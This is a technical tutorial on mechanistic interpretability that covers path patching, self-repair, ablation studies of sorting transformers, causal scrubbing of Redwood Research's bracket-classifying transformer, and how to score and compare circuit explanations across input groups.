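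Ordinary patching and ablation measure the total effect of changing an activation. A researcher can measure the direct effect by holding the later components at their original values, so that only the activation's own contribution to the final residual stream changes.

Path patching generalises this by letting a change reach only one chosen component. Suppose a head detects that the first bracket is a closing one. The head might add evidence for "unbalanced" directly to the output, or an MLP might take its signal as input and combine it with the other checks. Ordinary patching can give the same result in both cases. With path patching, the researcher changes the head's signal only in the MLP's input, or only in the direct path to the output, and sees which change affects the output.

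A network has far more paths than components, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and moving on to paths once those tests have narrowed the search. Researchers can use the same method to trace an actor's name through a film-review classifier. They can also make many replacements at once to test a complete explanation, as in causal scrubbing.

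### Self-repair

When a check is redundant, the signal that remains after an ablation was already present before it. In self-repair, later components change their output after the ablation and make up for part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time and compared each later layer's direct contribution to the answer with its direct contribution in the intact model.

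In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which other researchers had suspected of causing this compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to cope without them.

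Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect with single attention heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the total effect of removing a head on the correct word's logit minus the direct effect. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to this logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

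Part of this repair happens without any later component responding. Before computing the logits, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 1. If removing the head shrinks the stream by 5%, the other contributions rise from 9 to $9/0.95 = 9.47$. The logit then falls by 0.53 instead of 1, so the division has repaired nearly half of the drop.

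Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation can have an especially large effect on the size of the stream. For one head in the last layer, where only rescaling could cause self-repair, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been increasing it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, keeping the scaling factor fixed, or using path patching.

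Another cause is that some components partly cancel what earlier ones write. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that such cancelling is common even without intervention. In five of the seven model families they studied, adjacent layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed too. A large direct effect may therefore overstate how much a component matters in an ordinary run.

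Backup is still part of the explanation in some cases. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with a later head doing it only if earlier ones haven't. They point to heads that help a language model complete a sentence with the right person's name only after another head is ablated, but do the same work in other texts without any ablation. The suggestion doesn't fit every head, since the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do more basic work, such as finding the previous word.

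For a bracket network, comparing total and direct effects on the logits can help tell these cases apart. If the checks add up, removing the start signal from `)(()` has equal total and direct effects, even though the network's answer doesn't change. If the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, a later component compensated for part of the removed signal. If an MLP combines the checks, the start head may have almost no direct effect, and path patching through the MLP is more informative.

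Redundancy and self-repair both make a component seem less important under ablation than it is, so an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component. Self-repair is usually partial, though, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that even 30% of a large effect is usually still visible.

### Two ways to sort a list

Ablation can also distinguish between networks that are equally accurate. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. At each step, the network had to find the next larger number in the list. A single attention layer can do this, but these networks had two, each with one head. The networks were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. All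 the networks they compared sorted lists of the training length perfectly.

Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer but kept the MLP that follows it. In some networks, the share of lists sorted correctly stayed near 100%, while in the others it fell to almost zero. Removing the first attention layer reduced the share to zero in every network. They call networks that need the second attention layer two-stage and the others single-stage.

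Two-stage networks also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, even when a list contained every number in the range, while single-stage networks failed more often as the lists grew. The main reason seems to be the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. If a list contains $K$ different numbers from the range 1 to $N$, the average share of gaps equal to 1 is $K/N$. For a range of 256, this share is about 6% with 16 numbers, 50% with 128, and 100% with all 256.

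Single-stage networks had trouble with small gaps even in short lists, and couldn't sort runs of consecutive integers. When trained on lists of 32 numbers instead, single-stage networks got 89% of the steps right on fully consecutive lists, and two-stage networks got them all right. A rate of 89% is low because, if errors were independent, only about 3% of lists would be sorted correctly. With training lists of 64 numbers, where small gaps are more common, single-stage networks also sorted consecutive lists perfectly. They could therefore learn to sort such lists, but the shorter training lists had too few small gaps for them to do so.

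### What the second layer was needed for

Gatmiry and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each gap size after ablating the second attention layer. Most two-stage networks still got every step with a gap of 1 right, although they could sort almost no complete lists. A minority lost accuracy at this gap. Accuracy on complete lists does not reveal this remaining ability, because one wrong step makes the whole list wrong.

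In most two-stage networks, the first layer has a shortcut for neighbouring numbers that differ by 1. Its coverage grows from about 6% to 100% as the lists get longer. The second layer is necessary for larger gaps, but an ablation scored on random lists would suggest that this layer is necessary for sorting in general.

The researchers tested the two routes separately by redirecting attention to a wrong number. In one experiment, they redirected the first layer's attention, but only along the path that bypasses the second attention layer. In another, they redirected the second layer's attention. They repeated both experiments on 23 two-stage networks with lists of 32 numbers from a range of 512.

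At a gap of 1, either change could make the network output the wrong number, though success rates varied between networks. On about 20% of inputs, each change worked by itself. At a gap of 20, changing the first layer's direct path had almost no effect, while redirecting the second layer's attention still worked nearly every time. These results support the division of labour that the ablations suggested and show that both routes can influence the same answer.

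The first layer may also help the second with larger gaps. At average gaps, the second head attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, and the first head 86%. When the researchers forced the first head to attend to some larger number, the second head usually focused on a number between the current one and that target, so they suggest that the first layer gives the second an upper limit for its search. The effect levelled off for distant targets. When the current number was 250, the second head's focus stopped rising at about 300.

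Small changes to the initial weights could determine which type a network became. When both layers had an initial scale of 0.01, 26% of 100 networks became two-stage. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased that share to 100%, while raising only the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. The width of the residual stream also mattered. With all else equal, every network with a width of 32 became two-stage, and none with a width of 80 did.

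The link between using a single stage and failing on longer lists held only in networks with one head per layer. With two heads per layer, even single-stage networks sorted longer lists well, and so did networks with only one layer. The ablation shows whether a network needs its second attention layer, but that alone doesn't determine how well it will sort long lists.

### When the simpler solution works better

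Gatmiry and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list of 16 numbers from 1 to 4,096, with repeats allowed. Ablation again showed that some networks needed the second attention layer and others didn't, but this time the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

Two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is rare in short lists but common in long ones. Single-stage networks handled these lists better but were worse with some kinds of repeated numbers. A possible reason is that a head's attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of its scores. Suppose the minimum has score $a_1$, and the second-smallest number appears $n$ times, each time with score $a_2$. For the minimum to get more attention than all the copies together, the scores must satisfy

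$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \quad\text{or}\quad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n.$$

With 100 copies, the difference must be more than 4.6. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a second layer may help produce such differences, but they haven't tested this.

In a third task, the networks had to pay out a sum by repeatedly choosing the largest coin no larger than the amount left. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second attention layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins. But the ablation no longer divided the networks into two clear groups, and many lost only part of their accuracy.

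## Worked example: a transformer that checks brackets

In December 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a study of a small transformer that classifies bracket strings. They had already worked out by hand how they thought it did this, and the study tested their explanation. One of the checks they had found was the redundant check on the first bracket.

### The network and its data

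The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 0.0 is the first head in the first layer and head 2.1 is the second head in the third. Attention works in both directions, so every position can read from every other. Position 0 holds a start token, followed by up to 40 brackets and an end token. The network's answer comes from position 0.

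The training set had 100,000 strings. About 92% were random strings of even length, with enough balanced strings added to bring the balanced share to about 26%. The rest were special cases, such as the empty string, and tricky strings that were difficult for other models. The researchers analyzed only the random strings, on which the network had a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%. It did poorly on the tricky strings, so their explanation covers only why it does well on random ones.

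### Reading the string from the right

The explanation uses proportions instead of running totals. Let $p_i$ be the share of opening brackets among the symbols from position $i$ to the end of the string. The count check is $p_1 = 0.5$, and the ordering check is $p_i \le 0.5$ at every position.

| String | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | Counts | Order, from the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
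| `(())` | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | pass | pass |
| `())(` | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | pass | fail |
| `)(()` | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | pass | fail |
| `()))` | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fail | pass |
| `((()` | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | fail | fail |

The last two strings get the opposite result on the ordering check when read from the left, but the final answer is the same because both fail the count check.

Head 0.0 computes these proportions. At an opening bracket, it spreads its attention roughly equally over that bracket and everything after it. For each opening bracket it attends to, it contributes a vector $h_{\text{open}}$, and for each closing bracket a vector $h_{\text{close}}$. Its output at position $i$ is therefore approximately

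$$p_i\,h_{\text{open}} + (1-p_i)\,h_{\text{close}}.$$

The two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995, where −1 would be exactly opposite. If they are also about equally long, the output simplifies to

$$\phi(p_i) = (2p_i - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

This is zero when the counts are equal, points one way when there are more opening brackets, and points the other way when there are more closing ones. The MLPs in the first two layers then turn it into pass-or-fail signals for the count check at position 1 and for the ordering check at every position.

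Heads in the later layers bring the results to position 0. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the count result from position 1. Head 2.1 checks all positions for ordering failures and attends mostly to the positions that fail.

### Where the start check sits

The signal that heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy also depends on whether the first bracket is an opening one. The researchers therefore describe the two heads as carrying a combined test, which a string passes if it starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A correct algorithm doesn't need to check the first bracket separately, but they found that the network does.

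The start check needs only the symbol at position 1, which is encoded there before the first layer, so a first-layer head could have copied it directly to position 0. According to the explanation, however, the check's result reaches position 0 only through heads in the second and third layers. A readout at position 0 might therefore detect the start check's result no earlier than the count check's.

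### What two of the heads contribute

The researchers first measured how heads 2.0 and 2.1 each affect the answer. They kept one head's output on a given string, took everything else in the final residual stream from random strings, and averaged the resulting log-probability of "balanced". If each head did only its own test, the strings would form four distinct clusters, one for each combination of passing or failing the two tests.

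As expected, both heads favoured "balanced" for balanced strings, and for strings that failed only the combined test, head 2.0 favoured "unbalanced" while head 2.1 favoured "balanced". But head 2.0 also favoured "unbalanced" for about half of the strings that started with an opening bracket, had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and failed only the ordering check. The researchers have some evidence that this happens because head 1.1 detects certain ordering failures and copies this information to position 1, where head 2.0 picks it up. Head 2.1 sometimes favoured "balanced" for strings that failed both tests.

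Larger models also have components with overlapping roles. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on balanced brackets, and found that many attention heads and neurons make predictions independently. Some are right across a wide range of inputs, while others are less reliable. The models make mistakes when the less reliable ones dominate. In the Redwood network, the overlap seems mostly harmless on random strings, since head 2.0 can reject many of the strings that head 2.1 misses.

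### Causal scrubbing on one string

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) describes the team's method. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram that links parts of the network to features of the input. If a head's output matters only because it carries the result of the count check, the researcher can replace it with the head's output on any other string with the same result. If a part doesn't matter at all, its output can come from any string. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once, choosing the strings at random, and measures how well the network still performs.

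Take `(())` as the reference string, and suppose the explanation is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the combined test, head 2.1 carries the ordering check, and nothing else writes anything important to position 0. One run could go as follows:

1. For each part of the network, draw a random string that agrees with `(())` on the feature that part is supposed to carry.

| Part of the network | Required result | String drawn |
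|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | passes the combined test | `())(` |
| Head 2.0 | passes the combined test | `()()` |
| Head 2.1 | passes the ordering check from the right | `()))` |
| Everything else | none | `)))(` |

2. Run the network on each of the four strings, and keep only the output of the part in that row.
3. Add these outputs together at position 0, and let the network's final step turn the sum into an answer.
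4. Compute the loss against the correct label for `(())`, which is "balanced".

The network never processes `(())` itself, and three of the four strings are unbalanced. If the explanation is right, the network should still output "balanced", because each head's output still signals a pass. The researchers averaged the loss over 2,000 such runs for each explanation.

If an explanation also covers where a head gets its information, the method repeats the drawing step one level down, with separate strings for the head's inputs.

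Chan and colleagues prefer replacing activations with ones from real strings, rather than with zeros or averages, because they want to test whether a component carries relevant information, not whether the network could do without it. Activations from other strings have the usual range and variety of values but no connection to the current string. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a broader, closely related theory of when an understandable algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network's detailed workings.

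### Loss recovered

The team reports the result as the percentage of loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{network}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{network}}$ is the intact network's loss, 0.0003, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the network's answers to different strings, 4.30. An explanation that fully preserves the network's performance scores 100%, and one that preserves none of it should score about 0%.

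The shuffled loss is so high because the network is very confident. Because 26% of the strings are balanced, a randomly reassigned answer matches the label $0.26^2 + 0.74^2$, or about 61%, of the time. The 39% that don't match must account for nearly all of the loss, at about 11 each. A loss of 11 on one string means the network gave the correct label a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

### Leaving out the start check

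In the first experiment, the researchers deliberately left out the start check. They tested the explanation that heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry only the count check and head 2.1 carries the ordering check. This explanation recovered 88% of the loss, and adding the start check raised that to 93%.

The difference is clearest on balanced strings, where the loss fell from 1.31 to 0.65. Under the first explanation, a run on `(())` could use head 1.0's output on `)(()`, since both strings have equal counts. But the head's output on `)(()` is evidence for "unbalanced", which pushes the answer for `(())` the wrong way. The second explanation rules out that replacement.

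When the intact network runs on `)(()`, removing the start signal may not change its answer, because of the OR problem from the previous section. Causal scrubbing avoids this by inserting the signal into runs on balanced strings, where nothing else would make the network answer "unbalanced".

The loss on unbalanced strings also fell, from 0.25 to 0.18. When `)(()` is the reference string, the first explanation has the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 come from strings with equal counts, most of which are balanced, so only head 2.1 can supply evidence that the string is unbalanced. Under the second explanation, the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 come from strings that fail the combined test, so all three heads can supply that evidence.

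The researchers point out that the 88% figure alone would have given no clear sign that anything was missing. A rough calculation shows why the omission had so little effect. If all the random strings had 40 brackets, about 13% of those with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets would start with a closing bracket. Since a string is drawn separately for each of the two heads, about a quarter of the runs on balanced strings would include at least one such string. Only 26% of all runs are on balanced strings, so the omission would directly affect about 6.5% of runs.

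It is also not certain what the extra check is. Among strings with equal counts, $p_2$ is above 0.5 if the first bracket is a closing one and below 0.5 if it is an opening one, so a string fails the start check exactly when it fails the ordering check at position 2. The improvement to 93% could come from heads 1.0 and 2.0 carrying that ordering result rather than a separate check on the first symbol, especially since head 1.1 may copy ordering failures to position 1.

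### Tracing the inputs to the start and count checks

The second experiment bears on this question because it separates the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0. According to the more detailed explanation, these heads depend only on the first bracket's own encoding and on head 0.0's output at position 1. The researchers took the encoding from one string that agreed on the first bracket, and head 0.0's output from another that agreed on the combined test. They drew all other inputs to the two heads at random. This recovered 88%, compared with 93% for the less detailed explanation.

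As a control, they also took head 0.0's output from a random string and still recovered 84%. The drop from 88% supports a role for head 0.0, but only those four points depend on getting its input right. The matching control for the start check would randomise the first bracket's encoding while leaving head 0.0 alone. A rise in the loss on balanced strings would then be much more direct evidence that the network uses the first symbol itself.

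The researchers also split head 0.0's output into the part that the formula $\phi(p_1)$ predicts and the remaining error. Replacing the error with the error from unrelated strings hardly changed the score. This supports the formula as a description of how the head encodes a proportion. It is not further evidence that the head computes the right proportion for each string, because the preceding experiment already relied on that assumption.

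### The ordering check, one position at a time

Head 2.1 has to detect a failure at any position. To test this, the researchers drew its input at each position from a different string, which only had to have the same ordering result at that position. This recovered 77% of the loss. The scrubbed network was strongly biased towards predicting "unbalanced". Its loss was 3.61 on balanced strings, which accounted for nearly all of its average loss of 0.97.

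The test is harsh because a single false alarm can change the answer. Suppose 2% of the replacements carry some sign of an ordering failure that the explanation doesn't account for. With 40 separate draws, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.98^{40}$, or about 55%.

The researchers traced many of the false alarms to head 0.0, which also gives some attention to the brackets before its own position. They replaced $p_i$ with an adjusted proportion,

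$$p_{\text{adj},i} = b\,p_{\text{before}} + (1-b)\,p_i,$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the share of opening brackets before position $i$, and $b$ is the share of attention that goes to them. The value of $b$ depends on the position and the length of the string. If the earlier brackets are mostly opening ones, the adjusted proportion can exceed 0.5 even when $p_i$ doesn't, and head 2.1 then treats the position as a failure. With the adjustment, the explanation recovered 84%.

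The adjusted algorithm still classifies every string correctly. At position 1 there are no earlier brackets, so the count check is unchanged. If the counts are equal, the proportions before and after any position average to 0.5, weighted by the number of brackets on each side. The head always gives the earlier brackets less than their proportional share of attention, so the adjusted value is weighted towards the later part and exceeds 0.5 exactly when $p_i$ does. The two versions of the ordering check can therefore give different results only on strings that the count check rejects.

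Another false alarm came from the end token, where the input to head 2.1 carries information about the last bracket. The researchers found this by replacing one position at a time and looking for patterns among the strings that caused high losses.

### A better score for the wrong reason

The researchers then made their explanation of the ordering check more specific, leaving out the adjustment for earlier brackets. They attributed the signal at each position to three components: the first layer's attention and the MLPs in the first two layers. They drew each component's output from a different string with the same ordering result at that position, and took everything else from a random string.

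The score rose from 77% to 84% with the more specific explanation, even though one would expect a more specific explanation to score the same or worse because it permits more replacements. A version that divided the input into only two parts scored 81%.

The researchers don't accept this as an improvement. When the whole input at one position comes from a single string, any false alarm in that string reaches head 2.1 intact. Mixing parts from several strings often dilutes the false alarm, so head 2.1 no longer responds to it. The explanation was still wrong about the same strings, but the mixing hid the errors.

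As a remedy, they suggest letting an adversary choose among the replacements that an explanation permits. An explanation that allows the parts to come from different strings must also allow them to come from the same string, so the adversary could choose the same string and recreate the experiment that scored 77%.

### The combined explanation and a constant guess

Finally, the researchers combined the formula for head 0.0 with the adjusted ordering check, which gave a loss of 1.22, or 72% recovered. This is almost exactly the sum of the two separate losses, 0.53 and 0.68, so the errors in the two halves of the explanation seem to be additive.

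A loss of 1.22 is worse than that of a constant guess. A program that ignores the brackets and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-0.26\ln 0.26 - 0.74\ln 0.74 = 0.573.$$

The table includes this constant guess alongside the main results:

| What was tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Count, start and ordering checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
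| Count and ordering checks only | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| All three, with the formula for head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| All three, with the adjusted ordering check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three, with the unadjusted check by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Combined explanation | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

One of the researchers raised this objection after publication, but replied that the explanation is still meaningful because the network is so confident that each wrong answer is penalized heavily. The researcher argued that rescaling the scrubbed network's output to a more suitable level of confidence should make it much better than a constant guess. Another commenter objected that, without a very thorough justification, nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess.

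The published accuracy gives some support to the reply. Suppose one keeps the scrubbed network's answers, which are right 82% of the time, but assigns each of them a probability of 82%. The loss is then

$$-0.82\ln 0.82 - 0.18\ln 0.18 = 0.47,$$

which is lower than 0.573. So the combined explanation does preserve some information about which strings are balanced. But the improvement is modest, and an accuracy of 82% is much closer to the 74% from always answering "unbalanced" than to the intact network's 99.99%.

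Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline knowing that it performs worse than a well-calibrated guess. They wanted to explain why the network gives its particular answers, and someone with no explanation would have to treat those answers as unrelated to the strings. They also caution that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing losses.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how serious the missing start check appears. If the constant guess counts as 0% instead, the explanation recovers only 9% without the start check and 48% with it. The same losses gave 88% and 93% with the previous baseline.

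One of the researchers later said, in a comment on *Causal scrubbing*, the post that introduced the method, that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. An average over all strings is especially hard to interpret when the network processes different strings through different paths.

### The same kind of network as a teaching exercise

ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, uses a bracket classifier of the same design in one exercise. A study guide to the course, arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, has students work backwards from the network's output and then reconstruct the count check. In its account, which is much like Redwood's, head 0.0 computes a tally at position 1, MLPs detect whether the tally differs from zero, and head 2.0 copies the result to position 0.

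The guide notes that attention patterns show where a head reads from but not what it writes, and that plots of neuron activity don't establish that the network needs those neurons. It recommends patching head 0.0 as a causal test but doesn't report a result. It describes the evidence for the count check as stronger than the evidence for the ordering check.

It also includes a plot of how much heads 2.0 and 2.1 contribute directly to the answer on 3,604 strings. Head 2.0 contributes most when the counts are unequal and head 2.1 when the ordering check fails, with some overlap. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the run used for the plot leaves out every string that starts with a closing bracket.

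Without these strings, the plot can't show a start check. Every remaining string passes it, so any effect it has on head 2.0 is the same for all of them, and the head looks as if it responds mainly to the counts. Redwood's version of the plot included strings with equal counts and a closing bracket at the start, which showed that the count check alone didn't fit head 2.0. A student who sees only the filtered plot could reasonably reach the explanation that scored 88%.

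The filter also removes many of the strings that depend on the ordering check. Among random strings of length 40 that have equal counts but are unbalanced, about 52% start with a closing bracket. Leaving them out is reasonable for a lesson on the count check. For an investigation of the whole network, it would be better to keep them and give them their own colour, so that students can compare head 2.0's contribution on `)(()` with that on `())(` and `(())`.

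## Checking a circuit explanation when inputs take different routes

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 bracket strings, and a shortcut determines its answer on 9,000 of them. A researcher's explanation describes the shortcut correctly, but its predictions for the other 1,000 strings are no better than a coin toss. The explanation will match the network's answer on all 9,000 and on about 500 of the rest, which is 95% overall but only 50% on the strings that require the full computation.

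In general, let $c$ be the shortcut's coverage, $a_s$ the explanation's agreement with the network on the inputs the shortcut covers, and $a_f$ its agreement on the others. The overall agreement is

$$A = c\,a_s + (1-c)\,a_f.$$

With $c = 0.9$, raising $a_f$ from 50% to 90% raises $A$ by only four percentage points, even though the improved explanation covers most of what was missing.

### Scores by input group

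The remedy is to report every score separately for each input group, name the worst group, and compare the explanation under test with two very simple explanations, one that always gives the same answer and one that contains only the shortcut.

Suppose the network labels all 9,000 covered strings "unbalanced", and the other 1,000 are half "unbalanced" and half "balanced". The table shows how often each explanation matches the network:

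| Explanation | Shortcut applies (9,000) | Other unbalanced (500) | Balanced (500) | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, then a coin toss | 100% | 50% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Always "unbalanced" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| Shortcut only, otherwise "balanced" | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| Shortcut and a rough full computation | 100% | 90% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

The first three explanations have the same overall score, and one of them ignores the input. Only the scores by group show that the fourth is much better.

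The worst-group score is reliable only if every group has enough inputs. If an explanation is right 90% of the time in each of six groups, and each group has 100 inputs, the lowest of the six measured scores will typically be about 86% by chance. Redwood's scores of 88% and 93% for the bracket transformer were averages over all strings, but the missing start check showed up mainly in the loss on balanced strings.

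### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers usually score a circuit by ablating everything outside it and comparing the output with the intact network's. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much the score depends on the details of this procedure. Their main example was a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

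The score is the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers. If $M(x)$ is the intact model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one, and $F(x)$ is the same difference with everything outside the circuit ablated, the score for one sentence is $100 \times F(x)/M(x)$. The researchers who discovered the circuit reported 87%. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

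- Ablating connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with ones from another sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only at those the circuit leaves out, also lowered the scores.
- Averaging over more sentences to get the replacement values raised the scores.

The version that best matched the original claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. That is, the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, so the ablated parts must normally weaken that preference.

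The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Dividing the averages gives $2/2.5$, or 80%. Averaging the two percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. A reader can't tell from either figure that the circuit was far from the model on both sentences.

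The real circuit had the same problem. Its scores varied widely between individual sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Scores were also systematically higher when the sentence named the giver before the recipient, as in "John and Mary", than in the reverse order. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single sentences, and they recommend also reporting the worst case.

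*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) did this for three published circuits, including the one for names. For each, it drew a million random pairs of an input and a replacement input, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's. For the names circuit and one that completes documentation in computer code, the worst pairs were more than five standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviations were also large, so the circuits' outputs on these pairs were far from the model's. Five standard deviations would not be alarming by itself, because the largest of a million values from a bell curve would be nearly that far above the mean. The worst case was much lower for the third circuit, whose task involves comparing numbers.

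Looking for the worst inputs is especially useful when nobody knows the right groups in advance. If the worst inputs share a feature, such as a particular word order, that feature can define a new group.

### A circuit depends on what the test varies

Miller and colleagues also explain why ACDC recovered two known circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros, but did poorly when they were activations from other inputs. One of these circuits calculates what share of the symbols so far are the letter x, much as a bracket head might do for opening brackets. Along one of the circuit's connections, the network uses only each symbol's position.

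Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the value of the connection that carries them with its value from another input changes nothing that matters, and ACDC deletes the connection. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so ACDC keeps the connection. The researchers who first ran this test had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that the network needs when values are replaced with those from other inputs, and ACDC and two other search methods all recovered it perfectly.

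A shortcut can disappear from a circuit in the same way. If every test string starts with an opening bracket, the start check always gives the same result, so swapping activations between strings can't reveal the check. A researcher who wants the circuit to include the start check must use replacement strings that fail it.

### When two circuits mean two mechanisms

A natural next step is to search for a circuit in each input group separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that these circuits can differ even when the network uses the same mechanism for every group.

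The researchers used a copying task. A language model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and has to predict the sixth. The rule is always the same, but the researchers built separate test sets from rarer and more common words. They ran ACDC on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran it three times per model on each of five sets, four for different word-frequency bands and one mixed, which gave 75 circuits.

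In the largest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that two circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as two from the same band. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.366 for circuits from different bands and 0.385 for circuits from the same band. Only 15% of the connections found in at least one of the model's circuits turned up in every band, which made the circuits look specialised, but repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits.

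To test whether the differences mattered, they started with the connections common to all bands and added those found in only one band. If the added connections did something specific to that band, they should have raised accuracy only on that band. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five sets recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

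The likely reason is redundancy. ACDC deletes connections one at a time. If either of two connections is enough on its own, ACDC can delete one but must then keep the other, and a small difference between the test sets can determine which one it keeps.

This negative result would mean little if the method could never detect two mechanisms, so the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue at the start to show which applied. One rule was to copy a symbol from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the later attention heads disrupted copying but not recall, while ablating the later MLPs disrupted recall but not copying.

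In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's test data. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and adding the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. So the transfer test detected separate mechanisms when they were present.

| Comparison | Overlap of circuits | Gain on other inputs as a share of gain on own inputs |
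|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words, largest model | 0.37 | 97% |
| Copying and recall, six small models | 0.21 | about −6% |

Researchers have to test transfer in both directions, particularly for sound shortcuts. Suppose a bracket network has a start check and an ordering check. A circuit found on strings like `)()(` might contain only the start check, and would fail on `())(`. A circuit found on strings like `())(` would contain the ordering check, which also rejects `)()(`, so it would work on both groups even though the network has two mechanisms.

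A difference between the two directions doesn't settle the question either. In the largest copying model, circuits from rarer words scored 92% on common words, while circuits from common words scored 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits from rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the circuits from common words. When they repeated the study on matching verbs to subjects, the difference went the other way in four of the five models. Ablating each suspected route separately, as they did in the small transformers, gives more direct evidence.

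Their circuits also record only which components are connected, not at which positions. Two groups of inputs could use the same connection at different positions, and the transfer test might miss the difference. This would be a serious gap for brackets, because the start check is distinguished by reading the first position.

In the same models, the logit lens readout settled on the final answer after 78% to 90% of the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common ones. But the circuits for rare and common words were largely interchangeable, so an answer that becomes readable earlier does not necessarily come from a separate shortcut.

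A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly it is tested. Many studies keep a selected component's entire output, even along connections the search deleted. This raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Such a lenient test can restore a missing route and make an incomplete circuit look complete.

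### Explanations that contain several algorithms

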